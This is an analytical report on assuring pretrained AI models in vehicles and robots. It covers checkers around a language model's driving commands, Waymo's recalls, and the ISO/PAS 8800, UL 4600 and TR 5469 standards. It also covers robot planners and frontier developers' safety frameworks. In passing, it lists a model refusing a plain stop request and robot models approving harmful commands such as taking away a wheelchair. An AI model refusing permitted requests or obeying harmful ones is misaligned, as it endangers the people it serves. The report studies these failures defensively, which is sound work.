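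A confidence threshold doesn't catch errors the model makes with high confidence. Monitors for unfamiliar inputs can also raise too many false alarms. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 95% of those scenes but also 1% of ordinary ones. It would raise about 105 false alarms for each correct one. That may be tolerable if the car only slows down for a few seconds, but not if it stops in its lane each time.

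### One wrong reply in example B

Suppose a driver in the middle lane of a motorway says "move over to the right", and the language model outputs "change lane left". The limit on commands allows this output because a left lane change is a permitted manoeuvre, and a check on the vehicle's state allows it because there is a lane on the left. A simple rule then compares the output with the transcript. Because one contains "left" and the other "right", the car stays in its lane and asks the driver to repeat the request.

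This comparison is reliable only if the transcript is correct. If the speech recogniser wrongly outputs "left", the transcript and the reply agree and the error goes undetected. The car also needs a rule that an empty transcript never leads to a manoeuvre, because the recogniser may return no text, as happened once in the Talk2Drive tests.

The last safeguard is a checker that uses the car's own radar and cameras. It blocks the lane change if another vehicle is alongside, but allows it if the lane is empty. The car then moves safely into a lane the driver did not ask for, and the driver may steer back abruptly.

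The checker's sensors also have limits. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h with a rear radar range of 80 metres might take five seconds to change lanes. Another car approaching from behind at 180 km/h would close that gap in 3.6 seconds. A lane that looked clear at the start may be occupied before the manoeuvre ends, so the checker must keep monitoring it and the car must be able to abort.

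| Fault | Safeguard that responds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model replies "left" to a correct transcript of "right" | Comparison with the transcript | The driver has to repeat the request |
| The recogniser hears "left" and the left lane is occupied | Radar and camera checker | The sensors may miss the other vehicle |
| The recogniser hears "left" and the left lane is empty | None | The car makes an unwanted lane change |
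| The reply arrives ten seconds late | Time limit on replies | The request lapses |
| The model refuses a plain request to stop | Keyword rule that works without the model | The rule misses less direct requests |

A checker can reject a bad command but cannot supply a missing one, so the last fault needs a separate rule.

### What Waymo and NVIDIA document

The parts of the Waymo Foundation Model exchange information mainly as learned numerical representations, which people cannot read. According to Waymo, the model also produces structured outputs, such as objects, their attributes and the road layout, which make it possible to check correctness and safety during driving. For example, an ordinary program can calculate whether a planned path crosses a listed object's position. Waymo also describes a separate on-board validation layer that verifies the paths its generative model produces.

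This documents the validation layer's design, but it is harder to tell how well the layer works. Waymo calls it rigorous without giving its rules, the share of bad paths it catches or what the car does after the layer rejects a path. The company also reports a more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, but that figure covers the whole service and does not isolate the validation layer's contribution.

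The layer's effectiveness depends largely on whether it has information about the road that does not come from the model. If it compares the path only with objects that the model detected, a path through a pedestrian the model missed would pass the check. Waymo says the model generates "signals for trajectory validation", which suggests that the layer uses at least some information from the model it is checking. The layer may also use independent information, but Waymo does not describe any.

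NVIDIA supplies models and computers to other companies, so it shares the design work with integrators. In the safety framework that Topan and colleagues describe, engineers turn the hazard analysis into requirements for monitoring, redundancy and fault-tolerant behaviour, and assign them to the parts of the vehicle. The framework mainly covers how to produce evidence that the vehicle meets them. NVIDIA's HySAFE-AI study describes more specific safeguards, namely a monitor, a path check and a path selector. It relies on expert scores, so it shows where NVIDIA's engineers would put these safeguards but not how many errors they would catch. NVIDIA's operating-system certificate does not show that either.

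Neither company's description is enough for an integrator to take credit for the safeguards in a safety case. The integrator would need results from testing the checker on known bad outputs, including some where the model missed something.

### Giving the model no safety rating

ISO 26262 lets engineers split a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent elements. One permitted split assigns the full integrity level to one element and only QM, the lowest classification, to the other. An integrator with a good enough checker might hope to apply this split to a pretrained model. The checker would then carry every safety duty, and the integrator would no longer need the supplier's training records.

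Suppose the carmaker in example B allows one unsafe lane change in ten million commands. If the model has no safety requirement, the carmaker cannot assume the model is usually right, so the checker alone must miss at most one in ten million unsafe commands. Demonstrating that would take about 30 million trials without a miss.

The carmaker could instead rely on the model giving an unsafe command at most once in 1,000. The checker could then miss one unsafe command in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 trials to show. But the argument would then depend on the model's error rate, so the one-in-1,000 limit would be a safety requirement on the model, whatever its official rating. If an update raised the rate to one in 100, unsafe lane changes would become ten times as frequent even if the checker performed as before.

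Abbaspour and colleagues give an example of how an unrated component can contribute to a hazard. A car is driving beside a motorway, but its perception software wrongly places it on the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something.

The hazard analysis rates severity and controllability at the second of three levels (S2 and C2) and exposure at the second of four (E2). Under ISO 26262 this combination gives QM, but an exposure rating one level higher would give ASIL A. ISO 21448 leaves exposure out of the corresponding step. Because severity and controllability are both above zero, the company has to assess the remaining risk.

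A checker that looks only for collisions or physically impossible paths might not react in time to prevent this accident, because the first error was to offer the function at all. Abbaspour and colleagues therefore require different kinds of sensor to confirm the road. Their example is hypothetical, and they assume that the remaining risk is too high. It shows that a QM rating doesn't rule out a serious hazard, but not how common such hazards are.

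They conclude that every AI perception component needs a full analysis under ISO 21448, including those rated QM. That seems right for any component whose output can move the car or switch on a driving function. An unrated model is easier to justify when a simple measurement can detect every dangerous output and the system has a safe state it can always reach, such as disconnecting a charger. A car at 100 km/h has no such state, because stopping suddenly is dangerous.

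### Operation under Clause 14

Some of the assumptions behind a vehicle's safeguards will turn out to be wrong on the road. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 calls for defined monitoring processes and a way of responding when a risk becomes unacceptable. The contents of ISO's 2024 draft divide the work into field data collection, evaluation of field risk, countermeasures, and a sequence of retraining, revalidation, re-approval and redeployment. They also include re-evaluating the assurance argument periodically, even if nothing has gone wrong.

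For the pedestrian detector in example A, field data collection could start with disagreements between sensors. When the lidar detects a person the camera detector missed, the robotaxi would save the recording. A vehicle with only a camera would have no record of the miss unless someone complained or was injured.

Suppose the recordings show that the detector missed six of 200 wheelchair users at dusk, while the safety argument assumed a miss rate of at most 1%. If that assumption were true, six or more misses would occur less than 2% of the time, so the engineers should treat it as false. The company could first end the service before dusk, then film more wheelchair users and retrain the detector.

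Revalidation has to cover more than wheelchair users at dusk, because retraining changes weights that the detector also uses to recognise cyclists and children, and it could make those detections worse. Someone with the authority to approve the detector then has to approve it again before it returns to the road. Waymo describes a similar loop, in which a grading model flags poor driving, engineers train and test a correction in simulation, and the company deploys it only after confirming under its safety framework that no unreasonable risk remains.

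The robotaxi company can take all of these steps itself. The carmaker in example B cannot retrain a closed model unless the supplier offers that as a service, so its main countermeasures are limiting commands, changing its instructions or withdrawing the function.

### A worked safety performance indicator

UL 4600 connects monitoring to the safety case through safety performance indicators (SPIs). Each SPI has a threshold, and crossing it suggests that a particular claim in the safety case may no longer be true. An accident rate alone would be a poor SPI for a detector, because it rises only after people have been hurt.

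Topan and colleagues give the example of a level 4 vehicle whose camera system must make no more than one error relevant to lane changes in every 10,000 hours. The claim in the safety case is that the true rate is no higher than this, and the indicator is the number of such errors per month, whether or not they cause a collision.

Suppose the fleet drives 40,000 hours a month and would average four errors at the permitted rate. Nine or more errors would then occur by chance in about 2% of months, so nine would be strong evidence against the claim. But if the true rate had doubled, a threshold of nine would miss it in 59% of months. A threshold of six would detect the doubling in 81% of months, but would also raise an alarm in 21% of months when the rate was exactly at the limit. The company could open an investigation at six errors and suspend automatic lane changes at nine.

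Topan and colleagues tune their automated analysis to flag too much rather than too little, and have people separate the real failures from the harmless events. They also look at how failures are distributed, citing Koopman's example of a vehicle that is safer than human drivers overall but whose accidents mostly involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests. Five errors in a month would not reach either threshold here, but if all five involved road workers, the company should still investigate.

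Indicators can also test assumptions. If the safety case assumes that one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, the fleet can measure the actual rate and check whether it still matches the assumption when the service expands.

### When the supplier changes the model

All of this evidence applies to one version of the model. In example B, the supplier could replace the model without changing its web address, and the carmaker's test results would then describe a model that is no longer running. A contract can fix the version and guarantee notice of changes. The carmaker can also send the same set of test commands every day and check whether the replies shift, though this could miss small changes.

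| Evidence | Hosted language model replaced | New version of the open-weight encoder adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's documentation and terms | Read again, including restrictions on use | Read again, including the licence |
| Tests of the model | Expire. Repeat tests of commands, refusals and response times | Expire. Fine-tune again, then repeat the detector's tests |
| Safety analysis | Review for new kinds of wrong reply | Review for new weaknesses and for weights shared with other sensors |
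| Tests of the checker | Stay valid for the same inputs and rules, but add the new model's errors | Stay valid on the same terms |
| Claims based on the model's error rate | Expire until new tests support them | Expire until new tests support them |
| SPI history | Start a new count | Start a new count |
| Tests on the vehicle's computer | Repeat the complete path from speech to manoeuvre | Repeat for accuracy and speed |

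Testing need not take long. The 30,000 trials needed to show that fewer than one stop request in 10,000 fails would take about 25 hours if each lasted three seconds, and less if the carmaker ran several at once. It could reuse its recordings of people speaking. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, lists a fixed test dataset for new model versions among its monitoring measures, with updates to the dataset when needed. A carmaker could do the same to compare two language models on identical requests. However, if engineers adjust the car's instructions until the new model passes those recordings, they need new recordings for the final claim.

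The withdrawal of a hosted model is harder to deal with. A car may stay on the road for 15 years or more, much longer than suppliers usually keep one version available. If the supplier withdraws the old version before the carmaker has tested its successor, the car has to stop accepting spoken requests for manoeuvres. A driver can manage without them, but a passenger in a driverless robotaxi still needs a way to stop it, so the stop function must work without the online model from the start.

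The robotaxi company in example A can keep its copy of the old encoder and choose when to change, though it might have to hurry if researchers found a backdoor in the old weights. Topan and colleagues separate the simulator, the vehicle software and the analysis with standard interfaces, so engineers can replace the vehicle software without changing the rest. The robotaxi company could use such a system to run old recordings through both detectors and compare their misses. A model that chooses the path also needs testing in a simulation where other road users can respond, because they would have reacted differently to a path different from the recorded one.

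Under ISO/PAS 8800, a detector with a new encoder is clearly a modified AI system that needs re-approval. It is less clear whether the same applies when a supplier replaces a hosted model, because the standard does not cover that model's development. A carmaker should treat the replacement as a modification anyway, since the replies used to select manoeuvres may have changed. Standards outside the car industry have begun to treat change as normal. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes a specification from the European standards body ETSI for assessing conformity through recurring measurements of the live system.

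### Waymo's freeway restriction and recalls

In 2026, Waymo twice stopped driverless freeway travel after its cars entered construction zones. In the first case, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, records six incidents in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and later recalled 3,871 automated driving systems.

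According to the filing, the behaviour may have occurred because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second possibility matters when designing a checker or a fallback, because a rule that steers the car away from one danger can steer it into another. The filing does not mention the Waymo Foundation Model or identify the component at fault, so the incidents are not evidence about pretrained models.

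Waymo's remedy improved recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in one of these zones. The company also made it easier for remote staff to help. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software.

Closed-lane incidents recurred after the June update, so it had not solved the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. According to Waymo, none involved a collision or injury. Another car tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. These counts can't show whether the update made such incidents rarer without the number of freeway miles driven before and after it.

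California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department cited the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered these trips in five of its 13 operating areas.

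Waymo also issued two recalls, each apparently covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo kept the cars off freeways as an interim remedy. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Rivers reports that Waymo had fixed one of the two problems with software before filing the recall, and was still working on a remedy for the other on 30 November.

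In UL 4600 terms, Waymo narrowed its operational design domain (ODD). Excluding only construction zones would have been less disruptive, but the cars would have had to recognise those zones, which they had sometimes failed to do. Keeping a car off freeways requires only a map, so the company could act before it fully understood the failures. Waymo continued to operate on city streets, so its safety case still has to cover construction zones there.

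Reopening the freeways to Waymo will take more evidence than closing them did. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter reports that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and that it has not set a date for a decision. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

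## Robots that run pretrained models

ISO/PAS 8800 applies only to road vehicles, so a company that puts a pretrained model in a warehouse or home robot must find requirements elsewhere. UL 4600 can apply to some robots, but its lists of hazards come mainly from driving. Robot safety standards and cross-industry guidance on AI cover some of what these two documents leave out.

### From an instruction to a movement

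A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for a VLA that runs on the robot itself, lists text, images and readings of the robot's posture as inputs. The model outputs numbers that specify how the robot should move. After each movement, it uses new sensor readings to calculate the next one. Google DeepMind based the model on its Gemma language models and trained it on images, text and data recorded from robots.

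For longer tasks, a second model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, does the planning. It is a vision-language model built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) explains that ER 2 works out the steps, calls a VLA to carry them out and tracks progress until the task is done. With a larger VLA, the humanoid robot Apollo 2 can respond to a spoken request by walking to a table, picking up a watering can and putting it in a bin on a low shelf.

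Parada reports that engineers can adapt the on-device model to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. In Google DeepMind's tests, the success rate rose with more training data, reaching 75.6% on one new robot and 53.3% on another. These figures are weak evidence about safety, because a failure such as dropping a cup may be harmless, and a robot that traps someone's fingers before delivering the cup still counts as successful.

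### What Google leaves to the integrator

Google DeepMind's model card for the planner, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits safety-critical uses, including any where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Read literally, this rules out most robots strong enough to be useful near people. Yet Parada promotes the same planner's ability to notice an approaching person and stop the robot. An integrator could try to reconcile the two by protecting people with a separate system, so that a planning error cannot injure anyone, but an error could still cause property damage, for example by making the robot drop a box.

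Google DeepMind similarly recommends using conventional controllers with the on-device VLA to prevent collisions and limit force, along with safety mechanisms designed for the particular hardware. It tested the model mainly on standing robots with two arms, and says the risks of mobile robots are outside the model's current scope. A company that mounts the arms on wheels therefore has to produce its own evidence about those risks.

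Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which covers the earlier version 1.5, describes that version's detection of people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *Gemini Robotics ER*, Google's developer documentation, makes users responsible for keeping the area around the robot safe. Users must also inform identifiable people nearby and get their consent before the robot collects their personal data. In a warehouse, this could apply to every worker on the shift.

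### A warehouse robot under UL 4600

Suppose a company builds a two-armed warehouse robot on a wheeled base and fine-tunes another supplier's vision-language-action (VLA) model to take items off shelves and hand them to packers. A hazard analysis from MIT PSAS (2026) describes a comparable base, which travels at up to 2 m/s, day and night, in a space it shares with workers.

The scope clause of UL 4600's third edition refers to "vehicles" that can operate autonomously. Underwriters Laboratories also mentions mining, agriculture and maintenance, so the wheeled robot plausibly qualifies. The same arms on a fixed bench probably don't qualify, although their maker could still use the standard's method.

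That method carries over well because the company has to argue that the whole robot is acceptably safe, including the VLA and any flaws in its training data. The lists are less suited to robots. In its catalogue entry for the first edition, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), UL said it expected many list items to suit other ground vehicles but had made no specific attempt to write extensive lists for other applications. When Fratrik and Nneji (2020) presented the standard to the mining sector, their examples of abnormal conditions still included roads, pedestrians and emergency responders.

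| Subject in UL 4600 | What carries over | What the robot company has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Limits on places, lighting and speed | Limits on tasks and on objects the robot may pick up |
| Perception | Rates of missed and false detections | Workers crouching at a shelf, and hands next to the gripper |
| Bought-in components | Evidence about the VLA, whoever trained it | Tests with this robot's arms, grippers and cameras |
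| Safety performance indicators | Thresholds linked to claims | Contact forces, dropped items and emergency stops |
| Changes during the robot's life | Review of updates and repairs | Review whenever someone fits a different gripper |
| Remote operation | Correct response to remote commands | Evidence that the remote operator can work safely, which is out of scope |
| Mechanical hazards | Little, because details such as pinch points and sharp edges are out of scope | Requirements from a robot standard |

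The robot's one large advantage over a car is that it can usually stop where it is. If it takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s², it stops from 2 m/s in 1.2 seconds and 1.4 metres. A worker walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 1.9 metres in that time, so a laser scanner must trigger the stop when the worker is about 3.3 metres away. If the robot is moving at 0.5 m/s, 0.9 metres is enough. Engineers can build this safeguard by conventional methods, without any evidence about the VLA.

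An article in the Oxford Martin School's commentary series *AI robots can go rogue* argues that a physical cage cannot contain the risk from robots whose behaviour emerges as they work. That is too strong for a fixed arm, because a fence around its full reach keeps people safe whatever controls the arm. The argument is much stronger for the warehouse robot, because packers have to come within its reach to take an item. Unlike a car, which should never touch a pedestrian, this robot comes into contact with people all day as part of its job.

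For a handover, the company could limit the arms' speed and force instead of keeping people away. That would protect a packer from a hard push but not from an open box cutter in the gripper. The robot has to recognise the blade, and if only the VLA can do so, the safety argument depends on the VLA again. Stopping does not always put the robot in a safe state either. It could freeze while gripping someone's hand, and a humanoid may fall over if it loses power.

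### Hazards that begin with an instruction

Unlike a car, which has one main task, a general-purpose robot may accept almost any request. This creates hazards that a list written for road vehicles is unlikely to include. Lindahl (2025) reports on Carnegie Mellon University research in which AI models overwhelmingly approved a command for a robot to take a wheelchair, crutch or cane from the person using it. A home robot could do this even if it detected every wheelchair user perfectly.

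Models also struggle with limits that are specific to one robot. *ARC* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind benchmark in which no major model of 2025 had a violation rate below 30% when it had to combine such limits with physics and images. Google DeepMind reports that ER 2 follows safety constraints better than its earlier robotics models. In *Inspect Robots* (2026), researchers gave unsafe instructions to six newer models controlling robots. Four of the six, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped doll. Refusing most of the time is not reliable enough for an integrator to use as the only safeguard.

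The company can add these hazards to its safety case, since UL 4600 requires design teams to extend the lists. The company would also need guidance on the robot's specific functions, such as carrying fragile cargo, because UL 4600 leaves those to other standards. Underwriters Laboratories expected future product standards to adapt UL 4600 for specialised uses.

### Usage levels and technology classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469

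ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is a report on AI and functional safety for all industries. Nemko, a testing and certification company, describes it as informative rather than mandatory. India has adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report concerns safety functions, which bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there, as the laser scanner does when it stops the robot. It gives an example of a classification scheme based on how a system uses AI and how well engineers can assure the technology.

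The table gives the usage levels, with possible examples for the warehouse robot.

| Level | How the system uses AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-related system, where the AI can make automated decisions | A model detects a person and stops the arms |
| A2 | In a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A model reports that the scanner needs cleaning |
| B1 | Only during development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A model helps to write the software that stops the arms |
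| B2 | Only during development, for a function that makes no automated decisions | A model helps to write the scanner's diagnostic software |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | The VLA moves the arms and a separate scanner stops them |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A model on an isolated computer answers questions about stock |

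Technology is in Class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. It is in Class II if those standards are insufficient but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods that reduce the risk enough. For Class III, nobody knew of adequate methods when the report came out. One component can contain technology from several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the report describes deep learning models as "more likely" to be Class II or III.

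A foundation model would therefore start in Class II or III. A person detector built on a pretrained encoder has a narrow task, so a company could argue for Class II with enough extra tests. A VLA that accepts open-ended instructions is harder to specify, and Class III seems more accurate if the supplier provides little evidence about its training. The scheme offers no adequate methods for Class III at levels A1 to C, but existing functional safety concepts apply to every class at level D.

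The company's VLA fits the report's example of level C, an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The company would like to put it at level D because the scanner provides the protection. But as with the lane-change checker in example B, an update that makes the model err more often would lead to more accidents even if the scanner worked as well as before.

To argue for level D, the company would have to make the scanner reliable enough for the worst behaviour the VLA could produce, and ensure that the VLA cannot interfere with the scanner. This may be achievable for stopping the wheels, but it is much less plausible for the box cutter, because the protective system has to recognise what the robot is holding.

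At every level except D, the scheme also assumes that learning ends before deployment. A VLA that is adapted with 200 examples and then has its weights frozen fits that assumption, but a robot that keeps learning from its work in the warehouse does not.

### The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440

ISO and IEC are preparing a Technical Specification in three parts. DIN, the German standards body, says Part 1 contains requirements for use alongside functional safety standards. Part 2 will give guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and Part 3 will give examples. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, ended on 11 April 2026.

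All three parts cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safeguards around AI, and AI as a development tool. The warehouse robot's scanner clearly belongs under conventional safeguards. BSI describes Part 3 as applying to all AI technologies unless it states otherwise. The scope statements don't mention pretrained, third-party or foundation models. Such models would be in scope as AI technologies, but that doesn't establish whether the requirements deal with missing supplier evidence. One of the methods in TR 5469 is failure analysis of the offline training process, which only the supplier of a pretrained model could carry out in full. A useful Part 1 would specify what an integrator may do instead.

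### Robot safety standards and learned control

ISO 10218 is the main standard for factory robots. The scope of Part 1, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers robots for industrial environments and excludes uses where the public has access. It treats the robot as an incomplete machine and doesn't mention AI or learned control. A robot with a vision-language-action (VLA) model is not exempt, but the integrator has no specific guidance on the model.

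Reichwein (2026) explains in *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer* that the 2025 revision dropped the term "collaborative robot" and made collaboration a property of the application. The same arm may be safe handing over cardboard boxes but unsafe handing over knives. Reichwein, who has a commercial interest in hardware safeguards, argues that this conflicts with models marketed as easy to move between robots. A new gripper changes the forces and the places where fingers can get trapped, so engineers have to repeat the safety work even if the model's weights stay the same.

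Reichwein's argument is convincing for force and stopping tests. It is weaker for some tests of the planner, such as whether it refuses to take away a wheelchair, because those results may carry over to another robot if the model and its instructions are unchanged. He would soften his position if the planned standard for balancing robots required new validation whenever a model was moved to a different body.

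That standard is ISO 25785-1. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists it as a committee draft under review. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced, including humanoids, in workplaces closed to the public. Its scope includes "all significant hazards" of intended use and foreseeable misuse. That should include falls caused by a learned controller, though the scope does not mention learned control. A separate Part 2 will cover integration. BSI says the standard is needed because ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots.

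Home robots come under a different standard, ISO 13482, which ISO is revising. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the proposed update covers hazard identification, risk assessment and different uses. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher, criticises the update for setting no limits and proposing no test methods for the complexities of people and robots working together. In the United States, UL Standards & Engagement has a standard, UL 3300, for service robots such as airport guides and restaurant waiters.

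### Who is the integrator?

A vehicle maker is normally responsible for the whole car, but responsibility for a robot is split among several parties. ANSI/A3 R15.08, the American standard for industrial mobile robots, has separate parts for the robot, the system and the user, and ANSI dates the part on users' responsibilities to 2026. Pretrained models add more parties. According to Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the planner can pass movements to any VLA, so one robot might combine a planner from Google, a VLA from a second company and arms from a third. A warehouse using the robot could hire a fourth company to fit the grippers.

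If the robot hands someone an open blade, each of these companies could blame another. A development interface agreement, as used in the car industry, would help if one company agreed to act as integrator for the complete application and the model suppliers agreed to take part. Google's terms instead make the user responsible for safe use.

Certification advice for robots is also less settled. UL Solutions' *Applying Automotive AI Safety Lessons to Robotics and Automation* recommends UL 4600 for autonomous vehicles. For robots, it suggests UL 3115, UL's own scheme for AI products, together with two general functional safety standards, IEC 61508 and ISO 13849. Although UL Solutions sells such assessments, its choice suggests that UL 4600 has not become the usual standard for robots.

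The models can change faster than a warehouse replaces its robots. Google DeepMind introduced the previous planner, ER 1.6, on 14 April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepMind launches Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 to meet precise physical AI demands* (2026). Google deprecated it on 31 August and now lists it as shut down. In its documentation, Google tells developers to upgrade by changing the model's name in their code. The integrator would still have to repeat its tests of the planner, but a wheeled robot can stand idle during them.

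## What frontier AI assurance could take from these standards

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, decide whether to release a model before they know which products will contain it. They face the encoder supplier's problem on a much larger scale, and they must also consider harms that no vehicle could cause, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

### How developers justify a release in late 2026

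Developers usually spread the argument over several documents. A safety framework is a company's policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. A system card accompanies a new model and reports its evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do and how it tends to behave.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets capability thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons. At that threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that small groups have not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It leaves the choice of evidence fairly open because it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports. It says these assess the models' capabilities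 together with the safeguards, while system cards cover only some aspects of risk.

Some of this work resembles a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their frameworks. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have drafted partial examples, including an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. The paper criticises this work for concentrating on the moment of release. It points out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.

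Companies can also change their frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

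State laws now make parts of this practice compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require frameworks and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours from 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The governor of Illinois signed a bill modelled on these two laws in July (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Its main addition is annual independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026), which start in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor could find that a developer followed its framework perfectly without establishing that the framework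 is strict enough.

### Lists of matters to address or exclude

UL 4600's prompt elements make a company consider matters it might prefer to ignore. A company that excludes one, such as snow, has to show that the exclusion is safe. UL (2021) suggested to NIST, the US standards agency, that the approach could extend to a "privacy case" or a "fairness case". A frontier developer could write a similar list for a general-purpose model and record, for each entry, its evidence or its reason for excluding it.

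If one entry is "the model gives commands to machinery", a developer that prohibits this in its terms would have to explain what happens when a customer does it anyway. The developer might estimate from its traffic how many customers already do, and describe how it would detect and stop them. Google's model card for its robot planner prohibits safety-critical uses, but a complete entry would also explain what happens when customers violate the prohibition.

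Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks and deals with other harms elsewhere, for example in its usage policy. The boundary between catastrophic and other harms is hard to draw. Feakins, Habli and Morgan cite a definition of catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much harm.

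In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), the safety engineers Bloomfield and Rushby object that the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit focus on worst cases without explaining how they were chosen. They add that minor risks can become intolerable at a vast scale. If one conversation in a million led to an injury, a service with 500 million conversations a day would cause 500 injuries a day. A list of risks to consider would not settle which ones are tolerable, but it would show readers which ones a developer had left out.

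### Assumptions that a user can check

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps. The first five establish the environment, the system's task, the hazards, the safety requirements, and whether those requirements address the hazards. They conclude that for a general-purpose model, application developers have to do these five steps. The model's developer should therefore ask which general claims would help application developers most. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly treats the conditions under which an argument is valid as an essential part of a safety case.

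For the carmaker in example B, a helpful claim might be that a named version of the model refuses at most one in 1,000 plain requests to stop. The developer would list the assumptions behind the claim, as the supplier of a safety element out of context does. One might be that at most 5% of the words in the transcript are wrong. The speech recogniser in the Talk2Drive experiment had a higher average error rate, so a carmaker using that recogniser would see that it could not rely on the claim.

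Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a machine-readable format for such claims. Each record contains the property, the measure, the result, the context, a plain description and the evidence, with a code that ties it to the exact model file. Software could then compare the supplier's context with the integrator's. Zhao's rules for combining records need more care. When two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote, Zhao suggests using the lower score as a conservative estimate for the pair. But if the pair succeeds only when both models are right, and they fail on different inputs, the combined score could be as low as 0.4.

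The many results in system cards mainly support the developer's own decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk (the risk of harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions) as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. A carmaker cannot check that rating against anything in its vehicle.

### An agreement on who produces which evidence

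A frontier developer and a large carmaker could sign a version of the car industry's development interface agreement. The developer might agree to measure refusals, give a year's notice before withdrawing a model version, and report any serious fault it finds. The carmaker would test the model in the vehicle and send the developer examples of wrong replies.

No model developer could negotiate this with millions of customers. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) suggest giving application developers access to assurance evidence through a software interface, which would scale better. A standard package could serve most customers, and the model developer could reserve signed agreements for uses where a wrong output might injure someone.

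Developers already share evidence with outside evaluators, so confidentiality is not an absolute barrier. Anthropic reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, obtained results consistent with Anthropic's assessment of how far Claude Fable 5.1 could automate AI research. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request external review of Risk Reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. But these evaluators check the developer's claims about catastrophic risk, whereas a carmaker needs evidence for a claim about its own car.

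### Indicators tied to particular claims

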